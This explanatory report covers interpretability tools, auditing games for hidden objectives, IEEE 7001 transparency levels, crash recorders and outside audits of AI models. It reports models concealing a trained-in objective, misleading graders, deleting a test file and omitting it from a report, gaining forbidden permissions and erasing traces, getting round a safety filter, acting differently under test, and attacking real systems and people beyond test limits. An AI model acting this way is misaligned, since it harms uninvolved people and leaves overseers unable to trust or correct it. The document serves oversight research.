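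*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a graph of internal features to investigate a false report by Claude Opus 4.6. A user had asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the graph, an "ends in 91" feature was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. The model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and then relied on its own figure.

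Of these methods, tracing comes closest to showing the process. For the vehicle planner, a graph might show that a rain feature was active but contributed almost nothing to the choice, which neither a probe nor a list of active features could reveal. But each graph covers only one answer to one prompt, and any gaps or wrong labels in the dictionary carry over into it. The influences it shows are also estimates. Switching a feature off and seeing whether the answer changes is a firmer test of that feature's influence.

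### Models that describe activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. As *Activation Oracles* (2025) explains, researchers insert the activations into the oracle's prompt at reserved positions and add a question in ordinary language. They train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said, and hope it will generalise to questions nobody knows the answer to.

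Activation oracles are not always reliable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question could raise or lower scores by about 10%, and the oracles sometimes confidently invented answers. An oracle may also miss something that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle that reports no sign of rain may be unable to talk about rain. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes some of the weaknesses to the standard training data and objective, and proposes partial remedies such as supplying activations from several layers.

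The *natural language autoencoder* of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs no known answers. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, measured as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average activation)

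The finished versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

A description can score well and still be false. The verbalizer produced many false claims about the text the model had read, about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. One description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens. Auditors most want claims about what the model was planning, but these are harder to check than claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself.

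The verbalizer's initial training is another reason for doubt. It first learns from summaries written by Claude, which was instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer may have partly learned to write what an intelligent observer would guess the model is thinking.

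Interventions provide some reassurance that the verbalizer's descriptions reflect the model's internal state. When the first line of a rhyming couplet ended in "grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ended the second with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with the related words, and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the couplet then had a new ending, such as "mouse" or "house".

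In another test, a user asked for an odd number, but according to the instructions, even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more likely, even though the edit did not request an odd number. The description had apparently captured a belief that influenced the answer. However, the setup was fragile, and the original behaviour did not appear when the researchers tried it through the public version of the model.

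The table separates what each method measures from what somebody has to infer.

| Method | What the developer gets | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score along one direction | That the direction means rain, and that the planner uses it |
| Sparse features | Which dictionary entries are active, and how strongly | The labels, and whether the dictionary lacks an important entry |
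| Tracing | Each feature's estimated influence on one output | The labels, and whether switching a feature off has the predicted effect |
| Describing model | A passage of text | Everything the text claims about the model |

### Auditing games

Researchers test whether these methods reveal secrets by training one into a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known of these auditing games in March 2025. They first trained a Claude model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that it claimed all reward models share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. Its hidden objective was to do whatever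 it had learned that reward models score highly.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The result was encouraging, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and people cannot repeat the investigation once they know the answer. Later studies therefore use AI agents as auditors.

In one of these, by Bricken and colleagues, agents could succeed only when their sparse features were learned from data that included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that such features may work mostly as a complicated search engine for incriminating text, which would be of little use to an auditor who didn't already have that text.

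Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a repeat of the game using a natural language autoencoder trained only on generic data. Without access to the model's training data, agents with this tool found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The autoencoder's descriptions helped agents connect the model's odd habits to a single cause but did not help them find significantly more habits. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions of a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the reward models behind them.

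AuditBench tests a wider range of hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, one for each combination of 14 behaviours and four training recipes. The behaviours include flattery and a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and the researchers also trained every model not to reveal its behaviour. An agent could chat with each model and use one additional tool before submitting ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was correct.

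| Additional tool | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, from many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model's reply must begin with | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. Other internal tools did better, but their results depended on how the target had learned its behaviour. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from descriptive documents, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

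Internal tools could make a large difference in individual cases. With one model secretly biased against AI regulation, the agents succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, 8 with sparse features and 14 with activation oracles. But they succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that used only prompts. Some failures were also the agents' fault. With a model that cheated on programming tests, features pointed towards competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles.

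*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a newer method worked on all seven of the AuditBench models it was tested on. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that clearly showed their behaviour when prompted to. That is a sensible way to test a method, but the result isn't comparable with AuditBench's success rates, because an auditor can't limit an audit to models with strong hidden behaviours.

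### Internal readings in safety assessments

Developers cannot check their readings of a new model's internal state against known answers. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose features related to concepts such as deception and cheating, then flagged training transcripts in which one of them was unusually active. Software removed cases where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and people reviewed the most worrying groups of transcripts. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files describing how its work would be graded. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but did not reward or penalise the model for activating the features. Doing so might have taught it to misbehave without activating them.

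In several cases from earlier versions of Mythos Preview, the readings suggested something that the text did not state.

| What the model did | What it wrote | What the readings suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Used a macro, against instructions | Set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true, without mentioning a grader | The variable was a trick to mislead a grader |
| Deleted a test file that its own change had broken, when told not to modify test files | Argued that removing a file is different from modifying one, and left the deletion out of its report | Worry that a grader would penalise the deletion |
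| Gained forbidden permissions with code that then erased itself | Said the erasure would keep later file comparisons clean | The erasure was meant to avoid detection |

The readings suggested a motive for misconduct that an investigator could already see in each model's actions. That motive is uncertain. In the second case, the model had been told that passing tests would earn a reward, so the verbalizer may have been picking up that sentence rather than a worry about being caught. Sparse features indicated awareness of rule-breaking but gave no sign of a grader. Anthropic suspects that its dictionary lacked the right feature, and notes that the descriptions mentioned grading on about 10% of tokens. It did not test whether the apparent thoughts about a grader affected the model's behavior.

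In another session, the methods supported different judgements of the same action. After a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, the model wrote a workaround, and features for secrecy and evasion became active. But the verbalizer described the workaround as a legitimate part of the task. The features alone would have made the model look more deliberately deceptive.

Anthropic has relied on readings of internal state most for detecting evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed this awareness, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In the company's everyday coding sessions, the rate of awareness was about 0.3%. Opus 4.6 showed signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although it never wrote that it suspected a test.

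These rates are useful for comparisons because they fell when researchers made a test more realistic and moved in the expected direction under steering. They don't measure how strongly the model believed it was in a test. On a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the readings showed less awareness than the model's own text did, mainly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

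Later assessments have not settled how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each audit transcript. In 43% of them, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the Mythos 5.2 assessment for giving little or no estimate of how the model would otherwise have behaved. The criticism is fair, because a choice influenced by awareness of a test could be more or less cautious than the model's usual one.

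### Whether to trust the readings

The best argument for these methods is that they can lead to discoveries that other evidence then confirms. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. Researchers then found faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a verbalizer might report honestly on a model that lies, because its training rewards it for capturing whatever the activation contains.

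But the readings may add little to what a careful observer could work out without them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined four published findings from the verbalizer, including the Russian one, and concluded that Claude Opus could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

They also tested whether internal tools help predict behaviour that nobody had implanted. An AI agent looked for strange responses to a large set of mostly real user prompts, edited the prompts and measured the effect. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A second agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It saw the transcript, either alone or with information from activation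 oracles, a natural language autoencoder or sparse features. None of the tools improved its predictions, and this held for predictors from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing reason why tools that help in auditing games failed here. An implanted secret often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as reward-model bias when the request is for an omelette recipe. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. On the rain mission, a rain feature would be active simply because the prompt mentioned rain. The developer needs to know whether the rain affected the choice, and can find out more directly by removing it from the prompt and running the planner again. The experiment excluded tracing and steering, so its results are not evidence against those methods. Some questions also have no such simple check, including whether a model behaved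 well because it recognised a test without saying so.

As with written reasoning, finding nothing suspicious in a model's internal state is much weaker evidence than finding something suspicious. A suspicious reading deserves more weight once an intervention or independent evidence supports it. When a reading shows nothing suspicious, the dictionary may lack the relevant feature, the oracle may be unable to detect certain problems, or the auditor may have looked at the wrong tokens. Verbalizers are particularly likely to miss things in long transcripts, because they write about 500 tokens for each activation and running them on every activation would take too much compute.

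A clean audit can be weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective, as a rough calculation from audit success rates shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that auditors never report one that isn't there. If they find a real objective 15% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to 8.6%. Even with a 58% success rate, the best in AuditBench, the chance would still be about 4.5%.

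## Testable levels of transparency for users, bystanders and investigators

Few of the people who have to judge an autonomous system can examine its internal activity. Operators, bystanders and accident investigators all depend on what the designers decided to show, publish or record. One survey found that 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI include transparency. But the guidelines define it too vaguely for anyone to check whether a particular system complies.

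IEEE 7001-2021 is a standard meant to make compliance checkable. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft that IEEE approved later that year, so the final wording may differ in detail. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular audience. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and in a form meaningful to that audience. This definition partly merges seeing with understanding, but the tests mostly check whether a feature exists.

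### Five audiences and their levels

Each of the standard's five audiences has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most that designers can achieve. An assessor awards a level if the system demonstrably has the feature that level requires. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed product of the time would already have, and deliberately made the higher levels demanding. The table gives the levels for two of the audiences, in the shortened version that Winfield and colleagues wrote for robots.

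| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
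| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Unlike the investigators' levels, the users' levels do not build on one another, so a designer may offer a simulation instead of a manual. In 2021, the "why" and "what if" functions were still research problems for robots, but language models can now produce such answers easily. The standard requires honest information, but an assessor who checks only that the function exists won't discover whether its answers are faithful.

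At level 1 for the public, a system must identify itself as autonomous at the start of any interaction, and its appearance must not suggest otherwise. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects, because its sensors may record passers-by.

At the lowest level, certifiers get documents that show how the maker checked that the system works correctly and suits its purpose. At higher levels they may also get a simulation of the system, its source code and everything they need to repeat the maker's tests. For a system that learns, this includes the content and origin of its training data.

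The levels for lawyers and expert witnesses are mostly about the company. They begin with certified quality management, then add an ethical risk assessment (a review of the harms the product could cause), an ethical governance process, and complete audit trails for all three.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a product complies, and want makers to report the level for each group. Averaging the levels would also mislead, because an excellent manual for users doesn't make up for the lack of a crash recorder for investigators.

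The standard has no transparency scale for machine teammates, because IEEE (2022) excludes the transparency of one system to another from its scope. It therefore does not cover how transparent an aircraft should be to a ground vehicle that must coordinate with it.

### Specifying and assessing a system

Before building a product, a design team can write a *System Transparency Specification*, which lists the level the team wants for each group and the reason for it. For an existing product, an assessor writes a *System Transparency Assessment*, which lists the levels the product reached and the evidence for each.

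Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with nextVac, a fictional company that plans to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals. For users, the company requires levels 1 and 2, a manual and an interactive guide. For investigators, it requires level 3, a log that includes the robot's decisions. It also has to justify not requiring a higher level. Its reason is that the cleaner has only a few behaviours and does not learn, so an investigator could presumably work out the reason for a decision from the decision itself.

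The example assessment is of RoboTED, a fictional talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that the bear kept no event log, which would have made an accident almost impossible to investigate. Once the design includes a recorder, the bear reaches level 2 for investigators.

Comparing a product's specification with its assessment shows where the product falls short. The table makes this comparison for the vehicle aid, using invented requirements and findings.

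| Audience | Specification | Assessment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Levels 1, 3 and 4 | Levels 1 and 3: a manual, and a button that displays the reason for the last recommendation | No way to ask what the aid would do if the aircraft took 20 minutes longer |
| Bystander | Level 2 | Level 1: markings identify the aircraft as autonomous | No public information about what its camera records |
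| Investigator | Level 4 | Level 2: a time-stamped log of weather data, operator commands and vehicle movements | No decisions or reasons, and a format that only the manufacturer can read |

Suppose the designer does all three jobs. The operator can then ask about a 20-minute delay and learn that the boat would be better. But the aid still leaves out the rain, so only an operator who has already thought of it will ask. The walker can find out what the camera records, but not whether the aircraft is about to come lower. An investigator can find the fault after a failed search. The aid has gained one level each for the operator and the bystander, and two for the investigator.

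### What observers learned from a live view of a robot

Researchers at the University of Bath tested whether people who come across an unfamiliar robot understand it better if they can see its priorities. Their robot, R5, is a small tracked machine that searches an area for humans. It chooses between six "drives", such as roaming, avoiding obstacles, detecting humans and sleeping to save its battery. Software called ABOD3 displays the drives as a diagram and lights up the active ones.

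*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) reports two experiments. In one, 45 people watched a video of R5, and in the other, 55 visitors to a science centre watched the real robot. About half of the participants in each experiment also saw the display. Participants described in their own words what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who did not know which participants had seen the display scored the descriptions from 0 to 6.

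| | Video, no display | Video, display | Live, no display | Live, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of description, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Thought the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display nearly doubled accuracy in both experiments, without training or any explanation of the diagram. But people who saw it still averaged less than 60% of the available points. Some participants with science or engineering degrees thought the robot was mapping the room, or looking for something to throw into a bucket. In the live experiment, the share who said they understood the robot's objective rose to 89%, which suggests that some were more confident than their descriptions justified.

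*Using Other Minds*, Wortham's later doctoral thesis, found that a robot that spoke about its internal state also helped people understand it. On video, speech greatly increased people's confidence that they understood the robot. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones. Average accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of the thesis experiments.

A follow-up to the 2017 experiments added a measure of trust. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) put the display into a phone app that drew the diagram beside the robot in the camera's view. Among those who answered the question, 17 of 20 people with the app said they would trust a robot like this in their home, compared with 11 of 20 without it. People with the app also found the robot livelier and friendlier. Nearly everyone in both groups felt safe near it.

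Rotsidis and colleagues report the difference in trust as statistically significant (p = 0.038). Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with groups this small, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the same counts, so the evidence is weak. The researchers suggest that the app reassured people that the robot had no cameras or microphones to invade their privacy. But they also quote an answer from the app group that described the robot as "Occasionally taking pictures".

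Even if the rise in trust is real, it may not have been an improvement, because the researchers did not establish how much trust the robot deserved. R5 finds people with a heat sensor, which an animal can also trigger, but the display's diagram labels this drive "Detect Human". An observer who relied on the label would probably trust the robot's detections too much.

### What a recorder has to store

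In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder for robots and AI systems. Winfield and colleagues regard such a recorder as essential. Many cars have a simpler event recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why.

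The rain mission illustrates the difference. Suppose the aid has a level 2 log. It contains a weather report with rain in it, followed by a command to send the aircraft. At least three different histories would leave the same log:

- The weather report reached the aid, but the line about rain never reached the calculation.
- The calculation received the rain but gave it no effect.
- The aid counted the rain correctly, but somebody had set the weights so that saving fuel mattered more than arriving first.

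Each history needs a different repair, and in the third the aid worked as designed. A level 4 entry such as "aircraft chosen: 18 minutes against 30; conditions counted: wind, visibility" would rule out the third. To tell the other two apart, the investigator would also need a record of the calculation's input data.

Investigators can sometimes work out the reason for an output from inputs and outputs alone. If they have the same version of the aid, and it always gives the same output for the same input, they can delete the rain from the weather report and run the aid on the mission again. If the forecast is still 18 minutes, the rain had no effect on it.

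A recorded reason can also misstate why the system acted, especially if it comes from a neural network. The working group disagreed about whether systems should supply interpretations of their own behaviour, because these could introduce bias or error. Because the levels are cumulative, a level 4 recorder also keeps the inputs and actions, and investigators can check the stated reasons against them.

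### Two crashes in hands-free mode

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles on American highways at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, which controls speed and steering but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in March 2026 as *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. The table shows what the investigators could establish.

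| Question | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Was hands-free mode on? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the car or driver brake or steer away? | No | No |
| What was the driver looking at? | Mostly the navigation screen | Probably a phone held in front of the windscreen |
| When did the sensors detect the stopped vehicle? | Unknown | 0.4 seconds before impact |
| Why did emergency braking not start? | No record of the system's confidence | Confidence was 0, and braking required 5 out of 5 |
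| Did a car ahead hide the stopped vehicle until the last moment? | Probably not, judging by a witness's account | Unknown, because the recording covered only the last 2 seconds |

Most of the unknowns for San Antonio remain because the module that should have stored the sensor detections and camera images saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards, so the car still had some power. The NTSB never found out why the module failed.

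The driver-monitoring logs were misleading in both cars. They classified each driver as attentive for the last five seconds, although the San Antonio driver's gaze data showed mostly glances at the screen. In Philadelphia, the log showed high confidence that the driver was watching the road, but a photograph from the system's camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows a hand holding what looks like a phone. The log accurately recorded the system's conclusion, but investigators needed the photograph to see that it was probably wrong.

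The Philadelphia log was also not enough to fully explain why the car did not brake. It shows zero confidence in the stopped vehicle, but not the reason. The NTSB inferred that only the radar had detected the vehicle, and that the system did not treat a radar signal alone as enough for emergency braking. This is plausible because radar often misidentifies bridges and signs as obstacles.

Another part of the answer came from Ford rather than from any log. Ford told investigators that above 65 mph, the cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention this limit. Level 1 for users requires only a manual that sets out how the system behaves in different circumstances. An assessor who did not know about the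 limit could easily have accepted this manual.

The Philadelphia car probably reached level 2 at best on the standard's scale for investigators. It stored camera images, some sensor results, and its speed and braking, but investigators needed Ford to decrypt the data and a special tool from a supplier to read some of it. The NTSB says that without this help, neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB a month later.

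US rules for event recorders in cars do not require automation data. A 2024 amendment extends the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 but does not add this requirement. The NTSB had asked for automation data in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash. It has now recommended that regulators require new cars with partial automation to record when the system is available and engaged, what alerts it gives and any faults.

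According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The recorded exchange shows the immediate reason the car passed the bus, so investigators can go on to ask why the worker gave the wrong answer and why the car acted on it.

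### Whether a high level means calibrated trust

A high level on the standard shows that a system provides certain information to an audience, but not that the audience trusts the system appropriately. The assessment does not test whether users can predict a failure or reject bad advice, and neither do the trust readiness levels for spacecraft. Winfield and colleagues expect transparency both to build users' confidence and to calibrate it, but these aims conflict whenever a system deserves less confidence than people already have in it. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by listing over-confidence caused by explanations among the challenges they faced.

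The levels are a better guide for investigators, who do not rely on the system, but the San Antonio module would have counted as a recorder until it failed. An assessor could ask for a test in which the recorder must survive a crash and someone outside the company must reconstruct a decision from its data.

Users could have a similar test. The designer of the vehicle aid could show operators a set of recorded missions, some with the rain left out, and measure how much good advice they accept and how much bad advice they reject. A level that required a minimum score on both would come closer to measuring calibration. The test would take more work than checking that a manual exists, and its result would hold only for the kinds of failure it included.

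### Use and revision

IEEE (2022) lists IEEE 7001 as active and free to read, with no revision under way. IEEE makes a standard inactive after ten years without revision, so this one should need an update by about 2031. Winfield and colleagues hoped for more precise versions for fields such as vehicles and healthcare, but the working group has no active projects. IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, that covers transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. Published assessments of real products under IEEE 7001 are hard to find, and the best-known examples are still the fictional vacuum cleaner and teddy bear.

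Newer standards divide the subject differently. ISO/IEC (2025) sets out a taxonomy of the information that AI systems can provide and its relevance to different audiences. European standards bodies adopted the standard in November 2025. A separate IEEE group is writing a method for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and approved its first draft in April 2026.

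## What outside auditors of AI models can see

An external auditor examines an AI model for people who cannot examine it themselves, such as regulators, customers and the public. The auditor's findings depend on how much access the developer or the law allows. Suppose a coastguard hires an auditor to check the vehicle planner. The auditor might send it invented missions, read its recommendations and discover that it ignores rain. The auditor would need other kinds of access to find out why, or whether the developer already knew.

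### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows most of its categories of auditor access from software testing. With black-box access, auditors choose a model's inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also read its weights and activations and train it further. Grey-box access covers everything in between. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company built and tested the model, including help from its staff. It was written before reasoning models became common, so it has no separate category for raw reasoning.

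| Access | What an auditor of the vehicle planner could do | What the auditor could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Run a mission with and without rain | Whether rain changes the recommendation | Whether the planner fails on missions nobody tried |
| Raw reasoning | Read what it wrote before choosing the aircraft | Whether it considered the rain, and how it justified its choice | Whether the text reflects the decision |
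| Weights and activations | Search for a rain feature, or retrain the planner | Whether it can detect rain, and whether it has abilities it normally hides | Why the company built it this way |
| Training records | Count the rainy missions in its training data | Where the fault may have come from, and whether company tests had found it | How the finished planner behaves |
| Staff | Ask why the company released it | Which records matter, and who decided what | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |

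Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that a model has none, however many are run. White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use the results to find inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether a developer has removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it, because a few new examples are sometimes enough to bring a suppressed ability back.

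The case for reading a model's internal state is weaker. Its example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against this flattery than any number of balanced answers. But a classifier can also fail because it is the wrong kind. And in the AuditBench experiments, tools that used only prompts uncovered more hidden behaviours than tools that read activations.

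*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. This access provides evidence about the actual system, which documents alone do not, and the same methods work on any model. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

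A model may behave differently when it recognises the person testing it. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the effects were small on average, but that models were more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models don't, so auditors who read their reasoning cannot easily tell when a model has recognised them.

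### Why developers limit access

A leaked copy of a model's weights would give away trade secrets and could let people misuse the model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that raw reasoning makes distillation possible and sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Anthropic has said that it would generally seek to share a model's architecture with outside evaluators when this is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that such information could easily leak.

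Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. A technical one is an interface that lets auditors run almost any analysis on the weights without being able to copy them. For example, auditors might develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to be run on the real one. Preventing copying is difficult because some results, such as certain products of weights and activations, could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. A developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone else has to settle the dispute.

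One physical safeguard against leaks is to have auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. The legal safeguards come mostly from financial auditing, where auditors sign confidentiality agreements and must avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that employees may leak more than auditors would, since AI companies regularly hire one another's researchers.

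These precedents show that security is a reason to control access, but rarely a reason to refuse it. They are less helpful on auditors' independence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They would see roughly what the company's internal risk staff see, and would be free to publish what they found. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators who work beside a company's staff may come to share their outlook. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, also told him this, although he thinks auditors need access to people more than anything else.

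An auditor who talks to a company's staff every day learns more but may find it harder to criticise them. Rotating the auditors and having someone other than the company pay them might reduce this problem.

Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact information that was proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. An outside arbitrator could check those decisions and also settle disputes about access.

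### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Most audits of leading models depend on agreements with the developers. UK AISI, a government body, describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. In 2025 it tested several Claude models for misalignment, including Opus 4.5 before its release, and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, ran a pilot risk assessment in early 2026 in which developers shared internal models and their raw reasoning on agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw reasoning for a specific purpose.

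| Auditor and case | What the auditor could see | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research, the Hugging Face incident | The agents' reasoning and other records | OpenAI's agents had worked for several days to get into systems without permission |
| METR, OpenAI's internal monitors | The monitoring systems, which it tried to defeat | Weaknesses in which activity the monitors covered |
| Transluce, users' identities | Responses to the same tasks from different apparent users | Small changes in behaviour |
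| Independent researchers, the software service RubyGems | Evidence from outside OpenAI | OpenAI's agents had attacked the service months earlier |

Preparing for an audit can uncover problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR then came across a fourth incident, from seven months earlier, in transcripts that the search had missed.

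Anthropic responded by searching about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as serious. No outside team could read that many transcripts, but an auditor could check a random sample of the 98% that the software had not flagged for anything it had missed.

### Replaying a decision under changed conditions

The most detailed outside investigation of a single decision in 2026 began with a failure in UK AISI's own testing. In July, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised and potentially harmful action against real people unconnected to the test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting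 incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

While working, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that belief caused its actions. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary, from which the model continues. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before a harmful step and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 statements indicating that the main target was a real, uninvolved person and that the model was on the real internet.

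In some runs the auditors let the model continue, while another program made up realistic responses so that nothing reached the internet. In others they asked the model directly about the person and the limits of the test. Only the summary changed, so any difference in the model's behaviour must have come from the summary or from chance. This is the same method as deleting the rain from a mission and rerunning the planner.

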